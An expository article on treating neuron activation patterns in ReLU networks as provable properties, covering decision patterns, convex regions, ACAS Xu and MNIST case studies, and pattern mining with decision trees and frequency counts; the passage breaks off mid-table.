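# Neuron activation patterns as provable properties of neural networks

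## What does it mean for an activation pattern to guarantee an output?

Formal verification of neural networks tries to prove statements about a trained network's output for every input in some set, not just the inputs somebody has tried. Researchers usually define the set by the inputs themselves, for example as all images that differ from a given image by at most some small amount per pixel. The set can also be defined by an activation pattern. In a network built from rectified linear units, every internal unit is either on or off for a given input. For some combinations of on and off, every input that produces the combination gives an output with the same feature, typically the same predicted class. If a program can prove this, the combination counts as a property of the network, much as "never returns a negative number" can be a property of a piece of software.

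### Neurons, scores and a network small enough to run by hand

A feed-forward network uses layers of neurons to compute a function F that turns n numbers (such as pixel brightnesses) into m numbers. Each neuron in a hidden layer, between the input and output, multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases. In a ReLU network, the activation function is ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces any other sum with zero. The output layer takes weighted sums without applying an activation function. In a classifier, the m outputs are scores, one per class, and the predicted class is normally the one with the highest score.

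A neuron is on for an input if its value is greater than zero, and off if its value is zero. ReLU is the only step that isn't linear, so if we know which neurons are on, we can replace each of those by its weighted sum and delete the off ones to get a linear formula. But we don't know in advance which neurons an unseen input will switch on. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) attribute the difficulty of proving properties of these networks to the activation functions, because in the worst case a naive method splits a network of n ReLU neurons into 2ⁿ separate problems.

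Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, explain their approach on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two classes and no biases. Here it is, with its values for the input (1, −1):

| Unit | Formula | Value at (1, −1) | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₁₁ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(2) = 2 | on |
| N₁₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(0) = 0 | off |
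| N₂₁ | ReLU(0.5·N₁₁ − 0.2·N₁₂) | ReLU(1) = 1 | on |
| N₂₂ | ReLU(−0.5·N₁₁ + 0.1·N₁₂) | ReLU(−1) = 0 | off |
| y₁ | N₂₁ − N₂₂ | 1 | (score) |
| y₂ | N₂₂ − N₂₁ | −1 | (score) |

The input gets class 1, by a score of 1 to −1. Reading down the last column gives on, off, on, off, which is the input's activation signature: the complete record of every neuron. (N₁₂ is a borderline case. Its sum comes to exactly zero, and by the definition that makes it off.)

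### From a signature to a guarantee

An activation pattern fixes the state of some neurons and leaves the rest free. Gopinath and colleagues call it a "decision pattern" and define it as a partial function σ from the network's neurons to {on, off}. Each pattern places a condition on inputs, written σ(X), which an input X satisfies when

> N(X) > 0 for every neuron N that σ marks on, and N(X) = 0 for every neuron N that σ marks off.

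The inputs that satisfy the condition make up the pattern region, whose shape depends on which neurons the pattern fixes. Papers define "activation pattern" differently. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), for example, uses the term only for patterns that fix every neuron.

The other ingredient is an output property P, a condition on the network's output. Usually it says that some chosen class scores highest. The pattern guarantees the property if

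> for every input X, σ(X) implies P(F(X)).

In software engineering σ would be a precondition, P a postcondition, and the two together a contract.

In the small network, the pattern {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} guarantees the property P, "class 1 scores higher", that is, y₁ > y₂. Since N₁₂ is zero, N₂₁ equals ReLU(0.5·N₁₁) and N₂₂ equals ReLU(−0.5·N₁₁). N₁₁ is positive, so N₂₁ is 0.5·N₁₁ and N₂₂ is zero. Then y₁ is 0.5·N₁₁ and y₂ is −0.5·N₁₁, so y₁ > y₂. This proof uses no dataset, and it holds for (1, −1) and every other input that switches those two neurons the same way, however far it is from (1, −1).

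An implication of this form can also be true because no input satisfies the pattern. The pattern {N₂₁ on, N₂₂ on} is an example. The first condition requires N₁₁ to be greater than 0.4·N₁₂, and the second requires it to be less than 0.2·N₁₂. Since neither neuron's value can be negative, no input meets both conditions, and the pattern "guarantees" class 1 and class 2 equally. A guarantee is useful only if some inputs satisfy its pattern, so researchers also count those inputs.

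Gopinath and colleagues define the support of a pattern as the total probability, under a given distribution, of the inputs that satisfy it. When they have no such distribution, they estimate support by counting the inputs in a dataset that produce the pattern. Coverage is the share of one class's examples that produce it. For the small network, they list five inputs, of which (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) get class 1, and (0, 1) and (4, 3) don't. Only (0, −1) and (1, −1) produce {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off}, so the pattern's support, measured by counting, is 2 and its coverage of class 1 is two thirds.

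We can free some neurons, letting them be either on or off, to cover more inputs as long as the guarantee still holds. A pattern is minimal when freeing any neuron it still constrains would break the guarantee. For example, {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} is minimal. Freeing N₁₂ would include the input (4, 3), where N₁₁ = 1 and N₁₂ = 7. The scores are then −0.2 and 0.2, so the network outputs class 2. Freeing N₁₁ would include (−1, 0), where every neuron is off and both scores are zero, so the classes tie.

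A minimal pattern can still be larger than another pattern that guarantees the same output. By the arithmetic of the previous example, N₂₁ can only be on when N₂₂ is off, so the one-neuron pattern {N₂₁ on} guarantees class 1 by itself. It also covers more inputs, including (1, 0), which the two-neuron pattern misses. The minimal pattern a search finds depends on which neurons it frees.

### Proved, or only observed

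Suppose (4, 3) were missing from the list of five inputs. Three of the remaining four produce {N₁₁ on}, and all three get class 1. Someone working from the data alone would report that {N₁₁ on} implies class 1, with a support of three and no exceptions. The rule would be false, because (4, 3) also produces the pattern but gets a different class.

With two inputs and four neurons, it's easy to find the exception by hand. Hundreds of neurons require a solver, a program such as Reluplex that either proves the implication or returns an input that violates it. Solvers can take hours and sometimes time out without an answer, so much of the work on activation patterns checks the implication only on observed data. Gopinath and colleagues call a pattern with no exceptions in the data a "likely" property until a solver confirms it. Where a proof isn't feasible, they suggest aiming for a probabilistic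 guarantee that, among inputs producing the pattern, the expected share satisfying P is at least some threshold τ.

The probabilistic version depends on a distribution of inputs, so the estimated probability may no longer apply if the inputs in use differ from those in the sample. A proved implication covers every real-valued input that produces the pattern, including many "images" that don't resemble anything real. But it establishes only what F outputs, not whether that output is correct. If the network labels everything in some region a 1, the implication can be proved even if those inputs aren't images of ones.

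### Where the idea came from

Part of the motivation is an analogy with program analysis. An ordinary program branches at every if-statement. Symbolic execution, a technique from the mid-1970s, runs the program on symbols instead of concrete values and records the conditions, called path constraints, that an input must meet to follow each path. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a short function with two integer inputs, a and b, and an assertion. The assertion can fail on only one of the function's three paths, where a ≠ 0 and b = 0, and it fails there if 2(a + b) − 4 = 0. A constraint solver finds the solution a = 2, b = 0. Random testing would be very unlikely to find that input, since each of a and b can take 2³² values.

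A ReLU neuron behaves like an if-statement that passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. An activation signature therefore corresponds to one path through the program, and a pattern with free neurons corresponds to a set of paths that agree at some of the branches. Programs and networks are hard to analyze for different reasons. Gopinath and colleagues note that the programs in the literature on inferring properties tend to be small but full of loops, arrays and pointers, while networks have a simpler structure but can be massive.

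Guessing properties from data and leaving proof for later also has a precedent in Daikon, a tool that Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) describe in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*. Daikon runs a program, records the values the program computes, and reports properties that held throughout, such as a variable never being zero or always staying between two bounds. It calls these properties "likely" because another run might violate them. Likewise, an activation pattern that predicts an output throughout a network's training data might not do so on a new input.

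Networks need such guesses more than ordinary software does, because there is often no written requirement to check a network against. Engineers normally design safety-critical software from a specification, while a network learns from examples; Gopinath and colleagues call this a "lack of intent". *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a chicken-and-egg problem. People turn to machine learning because they can't write down a precise definition of, say, a handwritten 7, but verification requires that definition. A possible solution, and the hope behind much of this research, is to extract a candidate specification from the trained network. It is harder to say whether that specification can also serve as a standard for judging the network.

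### Two lines of work

Work on decision patterns began with the 2019 paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, NASA Ames, the University of Texas at Austin and Google. They look for many patterns per class, either within one hidden layer or covering everything from the input up to some layer. They use these patterns to explain predictions, split a hard proof into easier ones, and skip part of the network's computation. Their tool has since grown into a general package, which Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) present in *Prophecy*. It accepts conditions of the form "this neuron's value is at most 5.02" as well as on and off. Separate modules measure a rule's precision on held-out data and try to prove the rule with the Marabou solver.

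Chuqin Geng, Xujie Si and their co-workers developed the other line of work. Verification researchers mostly prove ball specifications, which require all inputs within a distance ε of a reference input to receive the same class. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls this "data as specification" and objects that the balls a solver can verify are too small to reach images the network hasn't seen. As a better specification, it proposes a single dominant "neural activation pattern" (NAP) for each class, drawn from neurons across the layers. A NAP is a pair of disjoint sets, the neurons that must be on and the neurons that must be off, so it is the same mathematical object as a decision pattern.

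A decision pattern can be useful even if it covers only a small part of a class, whereas a NAP is meant to cover most of it. A neuron is included in the NAP when it has the same state on a large enough share of the class's examples, and the 2024 paper then examines how many of those neurons a proof needs. More recently, the group has moved away from proof. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) builds logical rules from neurons in Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and fits those rules to data without using a solver to verify them.

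### Digits and aircraft

Both groups test their methods on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a network for MNIST has 784 inputs and ten output scores. The networks are small by modern standards. Gopinath and colleagues used one with ten layers of ten ReLU neurons for their proofs, and the 2022 NAP paper used networks of four and six layers with 256 neurons per layer.

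The aircraft networks come from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. It advises an aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Developers first stored its logic in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Katz and colleagues report that 45 small networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Those networks are an early prototype, but verification researchers have used them as a benchmark ever since.

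Seven quantities describe an encounter, but two of them only select which network to use: the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values (*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, 2022). Five times nine gives the 45. Each network therefore has five inputs that vary:

- the distance to the intruder
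- the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's own heading, relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed

The network has five outputs, one score for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. Between input and output are six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in all. The lowest score marks the best advisory, whereas in a digit classifier the highest score marks the chosen digit, so a typical output property here is "clear of conflict scores lowest".

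The networks take only five inputs, all physical quantities, so an engineer can read a region as a range of distances, angles and speeds and judge whether the advisory makes sense there. Nobody can do that directly with 784 pixel values. Gopinath and colleagues worked on one of the 45 networks and had 384,221 labelled inputs to mine for patterns.

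## What set of inputs does a pattern pick out?

An engineer can judge a region of ACAS Xu inputs only if its shape is simple enough to describe. If a pattern fixes the on/off states of some neurons and of all the earlier neurons that feed into them, a single list of linear inequalities describes its region exactly. Otherwise, the region can split into thousands of pieces, each with its own list.

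### Why closed patterns have convex regions

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a crescent isn't. The inputs that satisfy one linear inequality, such as w·X + b > 0, form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces are convex because w·X + b changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so if it is positive at both ends of a segment, it is positive everywhere between them. The overlap of any number of convex sets is also convex.

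Gopinath and colleagues call a pattern closed if, for every neuron it fixes, it also fixes all the neurons that feed into that neuron, directly or through other layers. An activation signature is closed because it fixes every neuron. A pattern that fixes only first-layer neurons is also closed, since only the input feeds into them. The pattern {N₂₁ on} from the small network isn't closed, because it leaves N₁₁ and N₁₂ free.

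Their theorem is that if σ is closed, then σ(X) holds exactly when

> Wᵢ·X + bᵢ > 0 for every neuron i that σ marks on, and Wⱼ·X + bⱼ ≤ 0 for every neuron j that σ marks off.

The constants W and b come from the network's weights and biases. Each fixed neuron contributes one half-space, and the region is the overlap of these half-spaces, so it is convex.

The proof shows by induction on the layers that, for inputs satisfying σ, every neuron in σ equals ReLU(W·X + b) for some constants W and b.

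1. For a neuron in the first layer, this is just the definition of a ReLU neuron.
2. A neuron N further up applies ReLU to a sum w₁N₁(X) + … + wₚNₚ(X) + b, where N₁ to Nₚ are the neurons in the layer below. Because σ is closed, it fixes all of them. Those it marks off equal zero and drop out. Each one it marks on equals ReLU(Wᵢ·X + bᵢ) by the previous step, and since its value is positive, the ReLU does nothing and the value is simply Wᵢ·X + bᵢ. What remains is a weighted sum of linear functions of X plus a constant, which is again linear.

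So N is on when that linear function is positive and off otherwise. In the small network, N₂₁ applies ReLU to 0.5·N₁₁ − 0.2·N₁₂. If both first-layer neurons are on, that sum is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2(x₁ + x₂), or 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂. If only N₁₁ is on, it is 0.5(x₁ − x₂). The formula depends on which neurons in earlier layers are on, but it is linear in each case.

This induction starts from an input that satisfies the pattern, so it only proves that such inputs meet the inequalities. The theorem also needs the converse, that an input meeting the inequalities satisfies the pattern. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves the converse for full signatures, and the argument works unchanged for closed patterns. The first-layer inequalities don't depend on any other neuron, so an input that meets them puts the first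 layer in the prescribed states. The formulas for the second layer are then correct for that input, so meeting the second-layer inequalities puts the second layer in the prescribed states. The same step repeats for each later layer.

An "on" neuron gives a strict inequality and an "off" neuron a weak one, so a region can include some of its edges and exclude others. A region can also have no interior. Stargalla and colleagues give a network with two inputs and six neurons in which seven signatures occur, and the regions of two of them are just rays.

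For a full signature, the output scores are linear in the input as well. The region can still contain inputs of different classes, because the boundary where two scores are equal may run through it. Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020), in *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, took one input from each of 127 signatures in a small network that predicts diabetes. For 53 of them, the signature didn't guarantee the class the network gave that input. Gopinath and colleagues handle this by adding the output property to the pattern. The property "class c scores highest" adds one linear inequality for each other class. These inequalities leave a smaller region that is still convex, and the property holds there by construction.

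### Why layer patterns have unions of them

A layer pattern σ doesn't fix whether the neurons below its layer are on or off, so each of them might contribute either zero or a linear function to the sums above it. Since no single formula covers both cases, we list every combination of on/off settings for the neurons that feed into σ and add each combination to σ in turn. Every input that satisfies σ produces exactly one combination, so the extended patterns divide σ's region into non-overlapping pieces. Each extended pattern is closed, so each piece is convex. With k neurons below, there are 2ᵏ combinations, but a combination contributes a piece only if some input produces it together with σ.

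There can still be many pieces. Gopinath and colleagues divided one pattern in the fifth layer of their ACAS Xu network, keeping only the settings that appeared in their data, and got 3,600 closed patterns.

The same division works for a pattern that fixes some neurons in several layers, as NAPs do. It also works for the numerical thresholds in Prophecy, which become linear conditions on the input once the neurons in earlier layers have fixed states. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also describe rules with these thresholds as unions of convex regions in the input space.

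The union of the pieces may not be convex. A first-layer neuron switches between on and off along a flat boundary (a straight line, if there are two inputs), and both sides of a flat boundary are convex. A deeper neuron's boundary is flat only within each piece. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call it a "bent hyperplane" and point out that it can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. At a bend, the angle on one side of the boundary is greater than 180 degrees, so that side isn't convex.

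### A map of the small network

The small network has two inputs, so we can draw its regions on a plane. It has no biases, so multiplying both inputs by the same positive number multiplies every neuron's value by that number, and no neuron changes state. Every region is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin, as Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) note for networks of this type in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*. This lets us measure a region by its angle, as a share of 360°.

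The two first-layer neurons switch along the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂, which cut the plane into four quarters. Substituting the first-layer formulas into N₂₁ and N₂₂ then shows where the second layer switches. Only the quarter where both first-layer neurons are on gets divided further, by the lines 3x₁ = 7x₂ and 2x₁ = 3x₂:

| N₁₁, N₁₂ | N₂₁, N₂₂ | Inequalities | Angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
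| on, off | on, off | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 90° | class 1 |
| on, on | on, off | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 3x₁ > 7x₂ | 68.2° | class 1 |
| on, on | off, off | x₁ + x₂ > 0, 3x₁ ≤ 7x₂ and 2x₁ ≥ 3x₂ | 10.5° | tie |
| on, on | off, on | x₁ > x₂ and 2x₁ < 3x₂ | 11.3° | class 2 |
| off, on | off, on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 0 | 90° | class 2 |
| off, off | off, off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 90° | tie |

The closed pattern {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} picks out the region in the first row, a 90° cone that points straight down and covers a quarter of the plane. The input (1, −1), whose N₁₂ sum was exactly zero, lies on the edge that is part of the cone.

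The layer pattern {N₂₁ on} combines the first two rows into a cone of about 158°, or 44% of the plane. This union happens to be convex, since the two inequalities x₁ > x₂ and 3x₁ > 7x₂ describe it completely. N₂₁ is on in every class 1 row and no other, so the cone contains exactly the inputs that get class 1, and no pattern that guarantees class 1 can have a larger region.

Gopinath and colleagues use {N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off} as their example of a layer pattern for class 1. The condition on N₂₂ is redundant because the two neurons can never both be on, so {N₂₁ on} picks out the same region.

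The region of {N₂₁ off} covers the remaining 202° or so, which is more than half a turn, so it isn't convex. Both (4, 3) and (−4, −4) switch N₂₁ off, but their midpoint, (0, −0.5), switches it on and gets class 1. {N₂₁ off} still guarantees the output property that class 1 doesn't win. The region of {N₂₁ off, N₂₂ off}, which guarantees a tie, consists of a 10.5° sliver and a 90° cone that meet only at the origin.

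Four neurons have 16 possible signatures, but only six occur here. The gap widens quickly as networks grow. Ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 pieces, so for ten first-layer neurons with two inputs, at most 56 of the 1,024 possible signatures cover a region with any area. For deeper networks with random weights, Hanin and Rolnick argue that the average number is at most about Nⁿ/n!, where N is the number of neurons and n the number of inputs. In their experiments, the count stayed fairly close to that level throughout training. For a network the size of the ACAS Xu ones (300 neurons, five inputs), the formula gives about 20 billion, compared with 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations. The estimate doesn't help when a network has more inputs than neurons, as with the 100-neuron MNIST network and its 784 pixels, because the bound they prove for that case is 2ᴺ, the total number of combinations.

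Data can reveal only a few of the signatures. The diabetes network has 22 neurons and about four million possible combinations, but its training set produced only the 127 signatures that Dingliwal and colleagues worked from. The number is small partly because the whole dataset has only 768 records. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, counting all the regions exactly is intractable in general, even with a single hidden layer.

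### Looser and stricter patterns

Freeing a neuron removes a condition, so every input that satisfied the pattern before still does. The region grows, or stays the same if the neuron was redundant. If one pattern fixes only some of the neurons that another fixes, and in the same states, the first is looser and the second is stricter. In 2022, Geng and colleagues trained a six-neuron network on 20 points in a plane. The ten points in one class produce two signatures, which differ only in the second neuron. Freeing that neuron gives a looser pattern that all ten points satisfy.

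If σ is stricter than τ, then σ(X) implies τ(X), so σ guarantees every property that τ guarantees. An input that satisfies σ but violates a property is also a counterexample for every looser pattern. For example, the input (4, 3), the earlier exception to {N₁₁ on}, also shows that the empty pattern, which fixes nothing, doesn't guarantee class 1, but it doesn't rule out the stricter {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off}. In their 2024 paper, Geng and colleagues call this relationship between patterns monotonicity, and their algorithms for removing redundant neurons depend on it.

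The group reversed its use of ≤ between papers, which can confuse readers who compare them. In 2022 it wrote the stricter pattern on the smaller side of the symbol, and in 2024 it wrote the looser one there.

The guarantee that a stricter pattern inherits can be an empty one, as with {N₁₁ off, N₂₁ on}, which no input produces.

One region can lie inside another even when the ordering doesn't relate their patterns. For example, the cone of {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} lies within the cone of {N₂₁ on}, but the patterns share no neurons, so neither is looser than the other.

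Because of the ordering, one proof for a layer pattern covers all its pieces. Proving the layer pattern from its pieces would require a proof for every piece that contains an input. Gopinath and colleagues proved all 3,600 of their ACAS Xu pieces, but those pieces came from settings in the data, and other inputs could reach the same layer pattern through a setting that the data never produced. When they tried to prove the layer pattern directly, they succeeded only with a stricter version that fixed more neurons in the layer.

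### Boxes inside a region

Even a convex region can be hard to interpret. A closed pattern that reaches the fifth layer of the ACAS Xu network can involve 250 inequalities, each mixing distance, angles and speeds. An engineer would rather have a separate range for each input. These ranges form a box, and if the box lies entirely inside the region, every input in it has the guaranteed output.

Gopinath and colleagues find these boxes by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are a lower end loᵢ and an upper end hiᵢ for each input i. A box has 2ⁿ corners, but each inequality needs to be checked at only one of them. For an inequality such as a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c, the left side is largest at the corner that takes hiᵢ wherever aᵢ is positive and loᵢ wherever aᵢ is negative. If that corner meets the inequality, the whole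 box does. So each of the region's inequalities becomes one linear inequality in the lo's and hi's, and the linear program maximizes the box's total side length, the sum of hiᵢ − loᵢ.

For {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off}, the condition x₁ > x₂ is hardest to meet at the corner (lo₁, hi₂), and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 at the corner (hi₁, hi₂). The program therefore requires lo₁ ≥ hi₂ and hi₁ + hi₂ ≤ 0. Because the cone is unbounded, suppose we also keep both inputs between −1 and 1. The box with the largest total side length then has x₁ running from −1 to 1 and x₂ fixed at −1, which gives a total side length of 2 but zero area. Dingliwal and colleagues maximize volume instead, which requires a non-linear solver. Here that would give a box with x₁ between −0.5 and 0.5 and x₂ between −1 and −0.5, with a total side length of 1.5 and an area of 0.5.

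The flat box also wrongly includes the point (−1, −1) at its left end. Linear programs don't handle strict inequalities, so the published procedure replaces > with ≥. At that point N₁₁ is off and the classes tie, so the guarantee fails. Requiring each "on" sum to be at least some small positive number would fix this.

Flat boxes also occur in practice. Gopinath and colleagues list 20 boxes for ACAS Xu in which the advisory is clear of conflict, and 18 of them allow only a single value for at least one input, usually the intruder's relative heading. The objective may not be the only cause, since the procedure also keeps each range within the values found among the inputs that support the pattern. If those inputs all have the same heading, the box must be flat in that direction.

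The boxes are still easy to read. One covers distances between 39,688 and 60,760, an intruder almost exactly 90° to one side and flying the opposite way, ownship speeds between 491 and 1,176, and intruder speeds between 242 and 382. Unlike a ball specification, a box doesn't have to be centred on a known input. This helps when the input is close to the edge of its region, where even a small ball around it can extend outside the region. Geng and colleagues draw such a case for their six-neuron network.

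A layer pattern needs a separate box for each piece. For MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues picked five images that satisfied the same layer pattern and computed a box around the closed pattern of each. They drew each box as two images, one with every pixel at its lowest allowed value and one with every pixel at its highest. The boxes from one layer pattern showed the same digit written in different ways, while a single closed pattern covered images that looked alike.

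## How are candidate patterns found in data?

Each neuron in a pattern can be on, off or free, so the small network has 3⁴ = 81 patterns, and an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons has about 10¹⁴³. That is too many to check with a solver, so researchers run the network on a dataset and look for on/off states associated with a particular output. One method learns decision trees from the states of one layer. The other counts, for each class, how often each neuron in the network is on. Neither method needs a solver, unlike the slower approach of starting from one input's signature and freeing its neurons step by step.

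### Decision trees on one layer

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no questions that ends in a prediction. In the 2019 method of Gopinath and colleagues, each question asks whether a particular neuron is on:

1. Choose a hidden layer and an output property P, and run the network on every input in the dataset.
2. For each input, record the state of every neuron in that layer and whether the output satisfies P.
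3. Learn a tree that predicts P from the states. The learning algorithm starts with all the inputs in one group, splits them by the neuron that best separates "P holds" from "P fails", and repeats this within each new group.
4. Read each path through the tree as a pattern. It fixes the neurons along the path and leaves all the others free. Keep a path if P holds for every input that follows it, and discard it if there is even one exception.
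5. Sort the remaining patterns by support, ready for a solver to check.

The answers in step 2 come from the network's own output, so the method doesn't need the correct class labels. For a classifier, a single tree can also predict the class directly, which gives patterns for all classes at once.

The 2019 paper illustrates the method with the small network's first layer and the five inputs listed earlier. P is "class 1 scores higher".

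| Input | N₁₁ | N₁₂ | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | holds |
| (1, 0) | on | on | holds |
| (0, 1) | off | on | fails |
| (4, 3) | on | on | fails |
| (1, −1) | on | off | holds |

The published pattern, {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off}, comes from a decision tree that splits on N₁₁ first. Only (0, 1) switches N₁₁ off, and P fails there. The tree then splits the other four inputs on N₁₂. P holds for both inputs that switch N₁₂ off, so that path becomes a pattern with a support of 2. The path where both neurons are on contains (1, 0), where P holds, and (4, 3), where it fails. No further split on this layer's neurons can separate them, so the method discards the path, and no pattern includes (1, 0).

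A standard learning algorithm would split on N₁₂ first. A common way to score a split is Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from the same group have different labels, averaged over the groups by size. A lower score is better, and N₁₂ scores 0.27 while N₁₁ scores 0.30. The inputs that switch N₁₂ off all have the same label, so the tree doesn't split them again and yields the shorter pattern {N₁₂ off}. This pattern has the same support and no exceptions in the data, but it isn't guaranteed to hold, because (−1, 0) also switches N₁₂ off and gives a tie. None of the five inputs switches both neurons off, so the mistake doesn't show up in the data.

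When a solver finds an exception to a pattern, Gopinath and colleagues add every neuron state in the layer that all the supporting inputs share. Both supporting inputs switch N₁₁ on, so this restores {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off}.

In the second layer, all three class 1 inputs switch N₂₁ on and N₂₂ off, and the other two inputs do the opposite, so either neuron alone is enough to separate the two groups. The patterns {N₂₁ on} and {N₂₂ off} both have a support of 3 and no exceptions in the data, so the choice between them is arbitrary. But only {N₂₁ on} guarantees class 1, since N₂₂ is also off wherever the classes tie.

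On ACAS Xu, learning a tree took about 45 seconds per layer. Five layers and five advisories yielded about 45,000 patterns, with between 734 and 3,923 for each combination of layer and advisory. Their support varies widely. One layer 5 pattern for clear of conflict covers about 109,000 inputs, more than a quarter of the dataset. In the same layer, the 776 patterns for weak left cover 3,742 inputs in total, or about five each. This difference is only partly due to clear of conflict being by far the most common advisory, because even the weak left pattern with the most support covers just 120 of those 3,742 inputs.

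Trees can also find dominant patterns, at least when layers are small. In the MNIST network with ten neurons per layer, a pattern that fixes six neurons in the seventh layer has a support of 5,333 for the digit 0, and the training set has roughly 6,000 images of each digit. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a pattern from a layer too close to the output may cover every input to which the network gives the same output, which makes the pattern uninteresting.

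### Thresholds other than zero

A tree can also test whether a neuron's value is above a nonzero threshold that the learning algorithm picks from the data. In the small network, this separates the two inputs that the first-layer states couldn't, because N₁₂ is 1 for (1, 0) and 7 for (4, 3). The rule "N₁₁ is on and N₁₂ is at most 4" fits all five inputs and covers all of class 1. But 4 is only the midpoint between the observed values 1 and 7. The input (2, 1) satisfies the rule, with N₁₁ = 1 and N₁₂ = 3, but its class scores tie.

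Gopinath and colleagues demonstrated the current version of Prophecy at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026. As Gopinath and colleagues describe the procedure, the user supplies a trained network, a dataset and the name of a layer, then chooses between states and values. The user also chooses what the tree should predict:

- the class the network outputs
- whether that class is correct
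- the class if it is correct, with one shared label for all errors
- any other label the user provides for each input

The last option lets the method work on networks that aren't classifiers. Gopinath and colleagues used it on a network that estimates the noise of an airfoil from five measurements. They labelled each estimate by whether its error was below 0.192, the network's average error, and mined rules for both outcomes.

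Prophecy then learns a tree with scikit-learn and keeps only the paths without exceptions. It stores each rule as a list of neurons, their conditions and the support, and tests the rule on held-out data. Precision is the share of inputs matching the rule that have the predicted label. Recall is the share of inputs with that label that match the rule, so for a class, recall equals coverage. Users can fix the random seed to make arbitrary choices, like the one between N₂₁ and N₂₂, repeatable.

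A solver can't check labels such as "correct", because they rely on the dataset's answers, which don't exist for unseen inputs.

The 2025 paper gives three example rules for an MNIST network whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons:

| Rule predicts | Layer | Conditions | Support | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct 2 | 32 neurons, on/off | 15 | 917 | 15.7% | 94.7% | 18.4% |
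| correct 5 | 10 neurons, values | 12 | 4,332 | 80.9% | 100% | 78.2% |
| an error | 32 neurons, values | 7 | 54 | 50.3% | 80% | 30% |

All three have 100% precision on the training data, but only because Prophecy discards every path with an exception.

The rule for 5, which looks much the best, applies to the last layer, where the ten neurons are the scores of the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets a ceiling on each of the other nine. This nearly restates the definition of the prediction, a problem Gopinath and colleagues had warned about in 2019. The rule doesn't quite guarantee a prediction of 5 either. The ceiling for 9 is 2,664, so 9 could still outscore 5 unless there are further limits on the inputs or the layer's values.

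Mining is more likely to find chance patterns when neurons far outnumber examples. Gopinath and colleagues tried Prophecy on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 497 pictures of cars and trucks. They recorded 263,168 values per picture from one inner layer and looked for rules that predict whether CLIP names the vehicle correctly. A six-condition rule for "correct" matched 92% of the correctly classified training pictures and none of the misclassified ones. On test pictures, the rule was right for 67% of its matches. The published percentages imply a test set of 100 correctly classified pictures and 49 errors, so CLIP was right on 67% of all test pictures, and matching the rule made no difference to the odds. The three-condition rule for errors was right on 4 of the 11 test pictures it matched, or 36%, when errors made up 33% of the set. Gopinath and colleagues write that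 the rules "show potential", but these results look more like chance. With so many values to choose from, a decision tree can nearly always find some that happen to separate a few hundred pictures.

### Counting states within a class

Geng and colleagues introduced the counting method in 2022, and it involves no search. It needs the training examples of one class and a frequency threshold δ between 0.5 and 1:

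1. Run the network on each example, and count for every hidden neuron how many examples switch it on.
2. Divide each count by the number of examples.
3. Add the neuron to the pattern as "on" if the result is at least δ, and as "off" if it is at most 1 − δ. Leave it free otherwise.

With δ = 0.99, the pattern for 7 includes a neuron if it is in the same state, on or off, for at least 99% of the training images labelled 7. The threshold δ has to be above 0.5, or a neuron could qualify as both on and off.

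A lower δ adds more neurons to the pattern, so the pattern becomes stricter and fewer images produce it. Geng and colleagues call δ a "relaxing factor", which can mislead because δ relaxes the requirement for including a neuron rather than the pattern itself. They mined patterns from MNIST's training images and counted the test images that produce them. In each cell below, the first number counts images of the digit itself and the second counts images of the other nine digits.

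| Digit (test images) | δ = 1.00 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (980) | 967 / 20 | 775 / 1 | 376 / 0 | 111 / 0 |
| 1 (1,135) | 1,124 / 8 | 959 / 0 | 456 / 0 | 126 / 0 |
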